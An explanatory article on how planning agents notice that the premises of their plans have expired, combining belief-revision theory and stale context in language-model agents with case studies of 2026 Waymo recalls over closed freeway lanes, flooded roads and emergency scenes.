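# How acting agents detect that the premises of their plans have expired

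## What a plan takes for granted, and how it stops being true

A plan is a series of steps that an agent chooses before it acts, to reach a goal. The agent can be a person, a robot, a driverless car or a program that edits files. Because it chooses the steps in advance, it has to make assumptions about the world in which it will carry them out, and the world may change in the meantime. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) lists reasoning about a changing world among the first problems studied in artificial intelligence, citing a 1969 article by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. It divides the agent's work into an off-line stage, which produces the plan, and an on-line stage, which executes it. If one agent plans and another executes, the second may have no record of what the first assumed.

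A *premise* is a statement about the world that must be true for a plan, or a step of it, to work. The agent's *world model* is all the information it has about the state of the world, whether stored, observed or inferred. An *expired premise* was true when the agent adopted it but no longer is.

### One trip and its premises

At eight in the morning a robotaxi, a taxi without a driver, picks up a passenger for the airport. It plans to follow city streets to a ramp, join the freeway, leave at the airport exit and stop at the terminal. For that to work, at least the following must hold:

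- The ramp is open. A road crew can close it in minutes.
- The painted lines mark the lanes in use. A row of cones overrides them.
- The traffic signals work, which they stop doing in a power cut.
- Ordinary traffic rules are in force. They are not when a police officer waves cars through a red light.
- The car can reach the terminal, and no security cordon stands in the way.

The ramp premise is probably stored in a map or a route database, where a program could look it up and test it. The premise about traffic rules may not be written down as a statement anywhere, because engineers can build it into the way the software drives.

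Some of the conditions a plan depends on are created by its own earlier steps. For example, a car must be on the freeway to leave at the airport exit, and it gets there by taking the ramp. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011) describes a system that distinguishes these conditions from those that must be true at the start. The conditions needed at the start are more vulnerable, because the agent does nothing to make them true. The others can also expire, as when somebody shuts a door that a robot opened two steps earlier.

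### Four bridges

Suppose a driverless truck plans a route over a bridge, which its planner correctly recorded as open last night. At six this morning, engineers found a crack and closed the bridge, so the plan's premise that the bridge is open has expired.

In another town, the map shows a road bridge where there has only ever been a footbridge, so the premise was already false when the planner adopted it. Watching for changes would never expose the error, because nothing changed. The error would come to light only if someone checked the bridge itself.

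If nobody entered a country bridge's ten-ton limit in the map, the agent's world model holds no statement about weight, so the agent has nothing to mark as out of date or list for checking. Organizations have the same problem. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, 2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders did not anticipate or had "forgotten" they were making. It directs planners to the assumptions that are both load-bearing (the plan fails without them) and vulnerable (some plausible event could break them).

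Suppose a bridge closes ten minutes after the truck has crossed it. The report of the closure is true and contradicts something in the world model, but no remaining step of the plan depends on the bridge being open. A truck that stopped to replan at every such report would stop often. The closure matters again if the truck has to return the same way.

Theorists of belief change use *revision* for correcting a belief about a world that has stayed the same, and *update* for changing a belief because the world has changed. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues illustrate the difference with a basket that holds either an apple or a banana. If you learn that it holds no banana, you can conclude that it holds an apple. If you learn that somebody has just taken out the banana, if there was one, you can conclude only that the basket holds an apple or nothing. Similarly, suppose a dispatcher knows that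 exactly one of two bridges was open yesterday, but not which, and then hears that the south bridge is shut. If the message describes yesterday, the north bridge was the open one. If a crew shut the south bridge this morning, it may have been the open one, and both may now be shut. A dispatcher who mistakes this morning's closure for a correction about yesterday will send the truck north, more confident than the evidence justifies that the north bridge is open.

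The evidence often doesn't show which repair is needed. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* discusses a bird, Tweety, whose wing a reasoner believes to be broken. When new evidence contradicts the belief, either the wing has healed or it was never broken, and the observation alone can't show which. Similarly, when a truck meets a barrier, either the map was wrong or the road has since closed. The truck should stop in both cases, but the cause affects what it should distrust next. A mapping error casts doubt on other entries from the same survey, while a new closure casts doubt on the state of nearby roads.

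Friedman and Halpern show in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* that much of the difference between revision and update depends on how statements are worded. The truth value of "At time 0 the block is on the table" never changes, while that of "The block is on the table" can. An expired premise is typically a true dated statement with its date left off. "The bridge was open on Monday at nine in the evening" is still true on Tuesday, but it no longer supports the conclusion that "the bridge is open".

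### Driverless cars and language-model agents

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines an *automated driving system* (ADS) as the hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and planning maneuvers, but not choosing destinations and waypoints, so the premise about the ramp and the premise about the lane lines may belong to different software. A robotaxi is normally a Level 4 system, which the current edition (2026) describes as automated driving under defined conditions with no human driving needed to mitigate risk. Those conditions are also premises, and in one example from the 2021 edition, the system is meant only for freeways with slow traffic, fair weather, good lane markings and no construction.

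The *prior map* is a detailed road map stored in the vehicle before the trip, typically showing lanes, curbs, signs and signals. It helps most where the sensors are weak. SAE International describes a highway driving system that uses a digital map, among other things, to get past a short stretch of obscured lane lines. An outdated map is dangerous on such a stretch because the cameras cannot see the lines that could reveal the error.

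*Remote assistance* is advice from a distant human to a vehicle that keeps control of its own driving. SAE International's example is a car that comes upon unannounced road construction, reports that it cannot proceed and receives a new path from the human. The car has already noticed that something is wrong when it makes this report.

If the trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle should reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. The United Nations forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A proposal for GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the minimal risk condition as a full stop with the parking brake on. Its examples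 range from driving to the nearest parking spot to stopping in the lane, which assumes that nobody urgently needs the lane.

A *language-model agent* is a language model that a second program, the runtime, runs in a loop. A language model is a program that takes a text, its *context*, and produces a continuation. The runtime places the user's task in the context, and the model writes a plan or a next step. When the model needs something from outside the context, it writes the name of a tool and the tool's inputs, such as a command to read a file. The runtime executes the command, appends the result to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. The agent's world model consists of what training left in the model's parameters and what the context contains, including any notes the runtime has saved from earlier sessions and loaded again.

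The simplest form of the loop never checks whether an earlier result still holds. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) shows the consequence with a coding agent that maintains a shop's software. The agent read a file that set the threshold for free shipping at 100. The experimenters then lowered the threshold to 50 outside the agent's view and asked whether an order of 60 qualified. The agent answered no. The old file contents had become *stale context*, which is information in the working text that no longer matches the world.

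### Why the agent may have no doubts

An agent may have no doubt about a premise that has stopped being true, and Friedman and Halpern's framework shows why. They describe a situation as a pair made up of the state of the environment and the agent's local state, which encodes what the agent has observed so far. The agent can't distinguish between two situations if its local state is the same in both. Suppose the bridge stays open one morning and engineers close it on another, but no sign of the closure has reached the truck. The truck's local state is the same on both mornings, so everything it computes from that state is also the same, including its confidence that the bridge is open. That confidence can fall only if the truck receives a cue, or if time passes and the truck takes time into account.

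Whether the agent does depends on how it carries its beliefs forward. In the probabilistic version that Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues set out, the agent finds the new probability of a state $s'$ by multiplying the probability of each possible earlier state $s$ by the probability that $s$ turns into $s'$, then adding up the products.

$$b'(s') = \sum_{s} b(s)\, p(s' \mid s)$$

If an agent is certain that the bridge is open, and its model assumes that open bridges stay open, it will remain certain however much time passes. Many formal systems make persistence the default because an agent that assumed nothing persisted would have to re-establish every fact at every step. The model could instead give an open bridge a one in a thousand chance of closing each day. This is a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a premise still true now stops being true. After thirty days without news,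 ignoring reopenings, the agent's confidence would fall to 0.999 to the thirtieth power, or about 97 percent. That is more realistic than 100 percent, but the agent would be just as confident about a bridge that closed this morning as about the one next to it that stayed open.

Too much certainty also makes an agent misread later evidence. When the agent receives an observation, it multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of that observation in that state, then rescales the results to add up to one, so a state that starts at zero stays there. If the truck's model rules out closures but allows for camera errors, the truck will attribute a barrier to camera error, no matter how many images show it.

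A common safeguard is to have an agent ask for help when its confidence is low, but an agent with no cue that a premise has expired will not ask.

### Four stages at which noticing fails

The simplest failure is that the agent never senses a cue. The barrier is around a bend, or somebody edits the file after the agent has read it. Reasoning better about the evidence it had would not have helped the shop agent, because nothing in its context suggested that 100 was out of date. It needed to read the file again or be notified of the change.

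At the next stage, the agent receives the cue but doesn't update its belief, or updates it only in part. A car may detect cones as objects to steer around and still represent the lane behind them as open. In an example from Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues, someone goes to bed believing the lawn is dry and wakes to find it wet. A full response is to correct the belief about the lawn, infer that it rained, and conclude that the road is wet too. An agent that stops after the first step still has an outdated belief about the road. Language models often stop there. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell that their memories about a user are out of date, and found that they struggle to see when one change should invalidate related memories. The best model evaluated reached 55.2 percent overall accuracy.

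An agent can also hold the right belief but let another goal outrank it. A recall that the robotaxi company Waymo filed in July 2026 involves two of these stages. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, says Waymo's cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they failed to recognize the zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Behavior alone may not show which stage failed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a car stopping for a school bus, then moving off while the bus's lights are still flashing. An onlooker cannot tell whether the car lost the right belief or let another goal outrank it.

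In language models, it is hard to separate holding a belief from using it. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer with an old value even though the context also contains the new one. Probes (small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity) could still recover the new value in open-source models. This could be described as a belief that did not change or as a changed belief that did not determine the answer. Either way, the remedy has to change how the model selects among the values it holds, because supplying the new value again would add nothing the model lacks.

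Lastly, the agent can change its belief too late. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (2013) measures the value of noticing in time as the difference, at each moment, between the value of the best alternative plan and the value of attempting a step whose premise has failed and then repairing the plan. For the robotaxi, this difference is large before the last turn to the ramp, when another route adds only a few minutes, and small at the barrier, with traffic behind the car. Even a recent check may not be enough, because the premise can expire in the *check-to-use gap*, the time between verifying a fact and acting on it.

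### Ways of noticing

*Execution monitoring* checks, while a plan runs, that the conditions it depends on still hold. *Map-change detection* uses sensor data to detect when the road no longer matches the prior map. Scheduled checking rechecks a premise after a set time, whether or not anything seems wrong. Notification relies on an outside party, which either sends a *notice* that a premise has changed or grants a *lease*, a promise that the agent can rely on a stored fact until a stated time. The agent must renew the lease to keep relying on the fact after that. The agent can also ask a human, who may understand the scene better than the software does.

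*Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025) defines monitoring as sensing with an intention to respond, for example by halting the action and replanning, so keeping a log that triggers no response does not count. SAE International says that a person who becomes aware of a fire alarm has not necessarily been monitoring it, and uses the term *receptivity* for the person's readiness to react. An agent that depends on notices needs receptivity, and it also needs someone else to be watching.

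Any of these methods can produce a *missed change*, where the agent keeps relying on an expired premise, or a *false alarm*, where it treats a valid premise as expired. A missed change may send a car up a closed ramp, and a false alarm may make it stop in a lane of moving traffic. Because both are dangerous, a designer cannot make the car safe just by having it treat premises as expired on less evidence.

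## Robotaxis in construction zones and on closed roads

Alphabet's Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Over the following year, its cars repeatedly drove onto freeway ramps and lanes that road crews had closed. Waymo described the first of these events in a recall report to NHTSA. Because the company wrote the report, it is the best public account of what the cars did, but Waymo has a stake in how it explains their behavior.

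### Ramp signs in Phoenix

In the version of the report that NHTSA received on July 2, 2026, Waymo counts one event on April 11 and five on April 19 in Phoenix, Arizona. Each time, a car drove past roadside ramp-closure signs and entered a freeway construction zone. As in the airport trip, the plan depended on the ramp being open, and the premise failed because of an ordinary, signposted closure.

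Waymo writes that its cars "did not recognize" the signs, which could describe two failures. The cameras may never have had a usable view, so the cue did not reach the car. Or the sign was in the image, but the software did not identify it or did not connect it to the ramp ahead, so the car received the cue and kept its old belief. Five events in one day count somewhat against a blocked view, since a passing truck would have had to hide the sign from one car after another. But a badly placed sign could have been hard to see from all of them. The evidence therefore favors a failure to update but does not establish it.

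The report also calls these zones "pre-planned". The closures were known before the cars set out, so a car could have avoided the ramp without reading any sign if it had received that information and its software had used it. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on April 20. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had put in place what Waymo calls operational mitigations, including better awareness of freeway closures. Waymo did not state where the restriction applied or when it ended.

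### Cones in the San Francisco Bay Area

On May 18, seven Waymo cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the Bay Area by driving between the cones that separated the closed lane from the one beside it. The gaps in a row of cones are wide enough for a car, but human drivers don't go through them because they know the cones mean the lane is closed.

Waymo said the cars failed to recognize the construction zone "and/or" wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Under the first explanation, a car treated the gap between two cones as open road. Under the second, a car might have detected that the lane was closed but chosen it as the safer way around a slow truck or debris in its own lane. Waymo did not name the other hazards or report how many of the seven cars fell under each cause.

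A car's behavior after it crosses the cones is further evidence of whether it had recognized the closure. A car that had recognized it and was using the lane only to get around something had reason to slow down and leave as soon as it could. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the letter acknowledging the recall, describes the defect as entering a closed zone and then continuing at speed. That is easier to explain if the car had not recognized that it was in a closed zone, but a car with the right belief may also have lacked any suitable behavior for the inside of a work zone. For the seven cars as a group, the record therefore supports both a failure to update a belief and a failure to act on one, but it doesn't show which occurred in any single car.

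*Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces a passenger's post from the same week, dated May 19, describing a Waymo that drove through cones, swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police, with sirens audible on the recording. The passenger reported feeling "utterly helpless". It is unclear whether this car was one of the seven. If the account is accurate, there were further signs that something was wrong after the car crossed the cones, and the passenger recognized the problem before the software did.

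Waymo does not blame the map in any version of the report. That is plausible, because a map showing four lanes is still right about the road's permanent layout when a crew closes one of them for the night. The premise that expired was that a lane on the map is open to traffic, and fixing map errors would not change that premise. Waymo left the recall form's field for the cause of the defect empty, so its explanation consists of the few words in the defect description and the chronology.

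### The recall and its remedy

The Field Safety Committee met on May 19 and restricted freeway driving again, this time until the company had found and addressed the root causes. SFist (2026) reported that the suspension covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. On June 8 Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, numbered 26E035. In the United States a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to the regulator of a safety defect, together with a free remedy. Waymo owns the whole fleet and could send out new software, so no car had to go to a garage.

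The recall covered 3,871 copies of Waymo's fifth-generation ADS, the only ones then able to drive on freeways without a human driver. The company estimated that all had the defect.

The first version of the report, which NHTSA received on June 17, promised only software to avoid construction zones and to detect when a car was inside one, along with "additional operational protocols". The July version lists six changes. Waymo did not match them to the events, but each fits a particular point at which a car can go wrong:

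| Change | Where it could help |
|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | The car sees signs or cones and still believes the lane is open |
| Construction zones rank higher against other freeway hazards | The car believes the lane is closed and enters it to avoid something else |
| Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a zone | The car recognizes the zone late, or is unsure |
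| Better response to authorized emergency vehicles when the car may be in a zone | Police or rescue crews try to stop or direct a car that has entered |
| Operational changes that identify planned zones and reduce the chance of entry | No cue is visible to the car until it is committed to the ramp or lane |
| More capability for remote assistance after a car has entered | The car cannot find its own way out |

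The third change, slowing down, is the only one that requires just a suspicion. Slowing down is less disruptive than stopping, so weaker evidence can reasonably justify it, and it gives the car more time to detect cues that confirm or dispel the suspicion. However, a slow car on an open freeway is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

The last two changes still depend partly on the car's own judgment. Information about planned zones doesn't cover emergency closures or crews that start early. Remote assistance helps only after somebody else, or the car itself, notices that it has entered a closed area.

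### When freeway service resumed

Waymo reported to NHTSA that it began updating the software on June 16, began resuming freeway operations on June 25 and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by June 29. However, Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) dated the return to July 29, in Phoenix, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow. Riders had to join an interest list and wait for approval.

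The two dates probably describe different things. Waymo's report refers to "freeway operations", which can include driving without members of the public, while the July announcement concerned customer rides. Waymo did not state who, if anyone, rode in the cars between June 25 and July 29. Public freeway service returned in one city on July 29, but the cars had started returning to freeways on June 25, so the time the remedy was in use before the next failures should be counted from June 25.

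Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* quotes a company statement that freeway service would resume across the entire service area, "including areas with construction". But Waymo kept the option of routing cars off the freeway for reasons known in advance.

### November

On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Popa (2026) gives both dates in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* and reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited both events when it barred Waymo from every freeway in the state. The DMV issues the state's permits for driverless cars. Its order took effect on November 11 and became public on November 17.

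The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people and equipment were working. Its spokesperson Jonathan Groveman stressed in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that had followed May 18. The order covers driverless testing as well as passenger service. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must supply evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are supposed to handle before the order is lifted. In June the company could resume once it judged its own update sufficient, but this time the DMV will review the fix and decide whether service and testing can resume.

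Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Freeway testing continues with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Popa counts the pause as the second freeway stop of the year, but does not include the restriction Waymo imposed on itself in April.

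Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two more recalls on November 20. One concerns intersections where a person is directing traffic. The other (26E086) concerns closed freeway lanes, and its documents show that the DMV's two incidents were part of a longer series. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane events between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury. The freeway recall covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. At the end of November, Waymo had no final fix, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

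The three events on November 9 came four days after the Burlingame closure, so at least some Waymo cars were still using freeways then. In May the company had restricted freeway driving the day after the seven Bay Area incursions.

### What the recurrence shows about the remedy

The cars were still unreliable at closures after the remedy. An incomplete rollout cannot be the reason, because Waymo had updated every driverless-capable vehicle by the end of June, and new vehicles receive the latest software.

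It is harder to judge whether the remedy helped at all. Waymo reported 13 specific events for April and May and 11 for the forty days from October 1 to November 9, but the second period may have involved far more freeway driving. The fleet had grown, and Austin, which was not on the list of cities in the May suspension, had joined the freeway network. Some incursions would still occur whether the remedy prevented nine out of ten or none, so measuring its effect requires the number of closures that the cars encountered and handled correctly. Neither the recall reports nor the DMV's statement includes that number.

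The failures could have continued after the update for several reasons. The cars may have become better at recognizing arrangements of signs and cones like those of April and May but remained weak at recognizing others. The new ranking may have put construction zones above some hazards but left them below the one that a car met in October. For planned work, the information about the closure may have been missing or wrong, or the crew may have changed its hours. Each of these problems would call for a different repair, and nothing published about the US 101 closure shows which of them occurred there. It isn't clear whether Waymo could have known about that closure beforehand.

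According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo describes the November defect as unusual circumstances in which a car may inadvertently enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it. The June defect also involved both entering and continuing. The change from "construction zones" to "closed lanes" may mean that Waymo now sees the problem as more general, since a lane can be closed without construction, or it may just be a choice of words.

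An investigator with the vehicle logs could settle much of this for each event by establishing:

- whether Waymo's systems listed the closure before the car arrived;
- when the cameras or other sensors first registered a sign, a cone or a work vehicle;
- when, if ever, the software marked the lane as closed;
- which other hazard, if any, it was weighing against the closure;
- how far the car then was from the last point at which it could have stayed out.

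Better recognition wouldn't have helped if the software had marked the lane as closed well before the entry, while a new ranking could only matter if the software had marked the closure. The June remedy was meant to cover both possibilities, which is sensible when a company is unsure of the cause or has found several. Because the remedy had both parts, the recurrence alone isn't enough to tell which one fell short.

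Keeping the cars off freeways is the only measure that needs no diagnosis, because a car that never plans to use a freeway lane does not depend on the lane being open. Waymo has done this in some form after every cluster of incursions. The restriction reduces the service Waymo can offer and lengthens trips that would normally use a freeway.

### How often it happens, and Waymo's safety record

Waymo said in November that it was serving more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. At that rate, its fleet would have made roughly 2.9 million trips in the forty days up to November 9, or about 260,000 for each closed-lane event. By this measure, the episodes are "largely isolated incidents", as the company has called them.

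However, most of those trips never came near a closed freeway lane, so they are weak evidence of how a car behaves when it reaches one. Suppose, for illustration, that one trip in ten used a freeway and that one in a hundred of those met a closed lane. The 11 events would then come from about 2,900 encounters, or about one failure in every 260. The true rate could be much better or much worse. A failure rate per trip can be tiny because the premise rarely expires, even if the car often misses the change.

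The events also cluster in time. Of the 24 that Waymo reported for specific dates or periods, 18 fell on four days, assuming that its autumn count includes the three cars near Burlingame. Human drivers make mistakes separately, but Waymos of one generation all run much the same software and start from the same map. If one mistakenly enters a closure, the next car to arrive is therefore likely to do the same. Information from the first car would be valuable to the others, if it or anyone watching recognizes what has happened.

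Waymo bases its case on its crash record. According to Potter, the company reports 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injury than human-driven vehicles, over miles driven with no human at the wheel. Those figures are compatible with everything the DMV objected to, because none of the autumn events involved a collision and so none would appear in a crash rate, however close a car came to a worker. Crash rates are good evidence about everyday dangers but poor evidence about a rare situation with people on foot in a freeway lane, where a few near misses may be the only warning before somebody is killed.

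Human drivers also enter closed lanes, through inattention, drink or impatience, and judging Waymo's cars fairly would require knowing how often. The DMV issued its order because the same kind of event had recurred after the company reported a fix, not because of a comparison with human drivers.

### A flooded road

Waymo's other road-closure problem of 2026 involved flooding, and the point of failure is better documented. On April 20, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, where the water was too deep to drive through. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected potentially impassable water and "proceeded at reduced speed". It describes the defect in similar terms, saying that on faster roads Waymo's cars may slow for such water without stopping. The recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

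The car slowed down, so the cue had clearly reached it and at least partly changed its belief about the road. The failure came between that belief and the action. Perhaps another goal took priority, such as not stopping in a lane where faster traffic might hit the car from behind, which would explain why the defect appears on higher-speed roads. Or perhaps, as the word "potentially" may suggest, the software gave the danger too low a probability to justify a full stop. Waymo did not report the reason. In either case, better water detection would have been only part of the answer, because the car also needed a rule to stop for water it might not get through.

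The flood case is also relevant to the construction remedy, which includes slowing down when a car may be in a work zone. Slowing is useful if the car uses the extra time to gather more information and then stops or turns away, but the car at the flood slowed and kept going.

From April 20, as an interim remedy, Waymo excluded more conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and map changes but leaving the car's own judgment unchanged. In effect, the company dropped the premise that these roads were passable. It did so for whole areas and periods, before any car had seen water. This avoids floods that a car would misjudge but causes many false alarms on dry roads. Map changes can therefore be part of a remedy even when nobody has found a fault in the map. About two weeks after the recall, SFist reported, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San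 Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and trouble with cars driving into flooded areas. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it demanded an amended report because Waymo had not yet described a final remedy.

### Wet concrete and a construction pit

Two earlier accidents involved other companies. In August 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into wet concrete in San Francisco. In August 2025 a car from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, fell into a construction pit in Chongqing. Both cars' plans relied on the premise that the road ahead would support the car, which expired when builders changed the surface.

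That premise is easy to leave out of a plan. Driving software mostly deals with objects that stand on the road and might be in the way. Fresh concrete is flat and gray, much like the pavement around it, so a sensor that measures shape will not detect it as an obstacle. If the Cruise car had no other evidence, it failed at the earliest stage, because no usable cue reached it. If it detected cones or workers around the concrete, it had a cue but did not infer that the surface was unfit to drive on. The car gets stuck in either case, so the outcome does not show which failure occurred.

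A pit is difficult for a different reason. From some way off, its near edge hides most of what lies below. Laser sensors measure the distance to whatever reflects their beam, so the pit may show up mainly as a patch of road that returns no reflection, and wet or dark pavement can also reflect weakly. The sensor data improve as the car approaches, but less distance remains for braking. The Apollo Go car could therefore have failed by changing its belief too late, the one stage that none of Waymo's reports describes. It could equally have missed or misread a barrier at the edge of the site. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know when the software first represented the pit or a barrier, and when the car began to brake.

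## Robotaxis at emergency scenes, police stops and school buses

A closed ramp usually has a sign beside it or cones across it, but the road at an emergency scene may look just as it did an hour earlier, with the same lanes and working signals. The expired premise is that ordinary traffic rules apply. For example, a police officer may hold up a hand against a green light, a fire engine may park across two lanes to shield its crew, or a hose may lie where cars normally drive.

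Comparing the road with the prior map reveals little at an emergency scene, because the layout hasn't changed. A road agency can list night work on a freeway in advance, but a fire comes without notice, and the whole scene may be gone in twenty minutes. Crews also arrange the scene as they work, so a car can arrive before they have put out any cones. Until they do, many of the cues usually mean something else. A parked fire engine resembles a delivery truck, which a driver would normally pass, and a hose is low enough to drive over.

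The correct response also varies. At a closed ramp, the car only has to stay out. At a fire, it may have to stop, reverse, or drive through a red light because an officer is waving it on. If the software cannot continue and falls back on stopping in the lane, the car may block an ambulance. When the officer leaves, the ordinary rules apply again, and the car often has to notice this without a signal.

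### Tesla and San Francisco

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after counting 11 crashes since 2018 in which Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Most happened after dark, at scenes with flashing lights, flares or cones. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so a human was supposed to be watching the road, and the investigation came to focus on whether Tesla did enough to keep drivers attentive. It led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023. In a driverless car, the software has to detect the emergency scene itself.

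In San Francisco, the fire department reported incidents involving driverless cars from Cruise and Waymo during 2022 and 2023. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* compared about 60 of these incidents with the more than 4 million miles the two companies had driven in the city since the start of 2023, a rate of fewer than one per 60,000 miles. No comparable figure existed for human drivers. But the article also pointed out that human drivers don't tend to freeze for minutes at a time, so the cars were making a kind of mistake that fire crews had rarely faced before.

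Miles are a poor measure here, as trips are for closed lanes, because most miles include no emergency. Understanding AI took it as obvious that the cars met ambulances and fire trucks far more often than 60 times and usually behaved better, which is probably right. But an ambulance passing with its siren on is an easier case than a street full of hoses, so a good average over both could hide a high failure rate at emergency scenes.

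### The letter of July 8, 2026

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless systems that it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, wrote that some cars had driven directly into active emergency scenes or blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, and that others had failed to recognize and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

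These complaints may have different causes. A car that drives into a fire scene has probably missed a cue or misunderstood it. A car that blocks an ambulance may have stopped because it detected the emergency, then had no suitable way to get clear. Better detection would help the first car, but it might make the second one stop sooner and still block the ambulance.

Morrison called the inability to detect such situations and respond appropriately a "functional insufficiency" rather than a minor software anomaly. Safety engineers use this term, which appears in the international standard ISO 21448, for hazards that arise although nothing has broken, either because the designers did not specify the right behavior for a situation or because the system doesn't perform well enough to carry it out. Morrison did not cite the standard, but if the term has that meaning here, the letter could mean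 either that the cars fail to perceive the scene or that they perceive it and do the wrong thing.

He also denied that emergency scenes are rare or extreme "edge cases". Each scene may have its own arrangement of engines, hoses and people, but a fleet as large as Waymo's will regularly meet emergencies, so its developer can't excuse a failure by saying that the software had never met that particular arrangement. Because the cars meet emergencies so often, they must also be handling many of them without trouble, but the letter included no count of those.

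Morrison called for action in the letter but set no performance standard. He named no companies or incidents, David Shepardson of Reuters reported, and he specified no penalties, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026). A week later, NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation into the issue, though it often does so for similar concerns, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). NHTSA said in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* that it had begun developing performance standards for automated vehicles and drafting new safety guidance.

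Morrison asked developers to present their solutions in meetings by the end of July, and they said little publicly at first. Waymo, which Axios took to be the letter's real target, declined to comment to Axios and did not immediately respond to Reuters. On the day of the letter, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, notified NHTSA of a recall over smoke at emergency scenes, but its safety committee had decided on the recall the day before. Waymo's November recall concerns manual traffic control, one of the situations first responders had complained about.

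Much of the earlier effort went into teaching responders how to handle the cars. Waymo reports training more than 35,000 first responders in person at over 150 agencies. In Texas, Trefz, Ivie and colleagues (2025), in *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, describe developing one guide to interacting with automated vehicles and another to recognizing them. Such training shortens blockages but doesn't help the car detect that the rules have changed.

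### Two blocked streets in Austin

Shortly before 2 a.m. on March 1, 2026, a gunman opened fire near a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. The city's emergency medical commander, Roger Patterson, told a council meeting that about eight minutes later a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, according to The Austin Chronicle. The ambulance took another route. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a police officer got into the Waymo and drove it into a parking garage within two minutes of reaching it, and officials said the delay did not significantly affect the response. In Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), an ambulance service spokesperson said the car briefly interfered with one ambulance's access.

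The second blockage that night lasted longer. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances and found four or five Waymos lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Fire and police crews signaled by hand for the cars to continue south. Battalion Chief Matt Holmes said they tried for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

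William White, an Austin police lieutenant, told the same meeting that the cars comply more with traffic signals than with officers giving directions, a problem his department had noted since July 2023. This explains a car that drives off on green while an officer is holding it back, but it doesn't fully explain Sixth and Guadalupe, where the cars stayed even though the light must have turned green more than once. They may have detected the emergency vehicles and treated waiting as the safe choice, or the software may have found no path it classified as clear. In either case, the cars could have been roughly right that this was an emergency scene but wrong about what the people in the street wanted them to do.

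In December 2024, Gizmodo reported Waymo's claim that its cars recognize hand signals from officers at active accident scenes. A car that follows one clearly positioned officer in a demonstration could still fail at two in the morning, with several people signaling at once amid flashing lights. Waymo gave the city what it called a detailed and confidential overview of the night, so the public account does not include any explanation of why the cars did not move.

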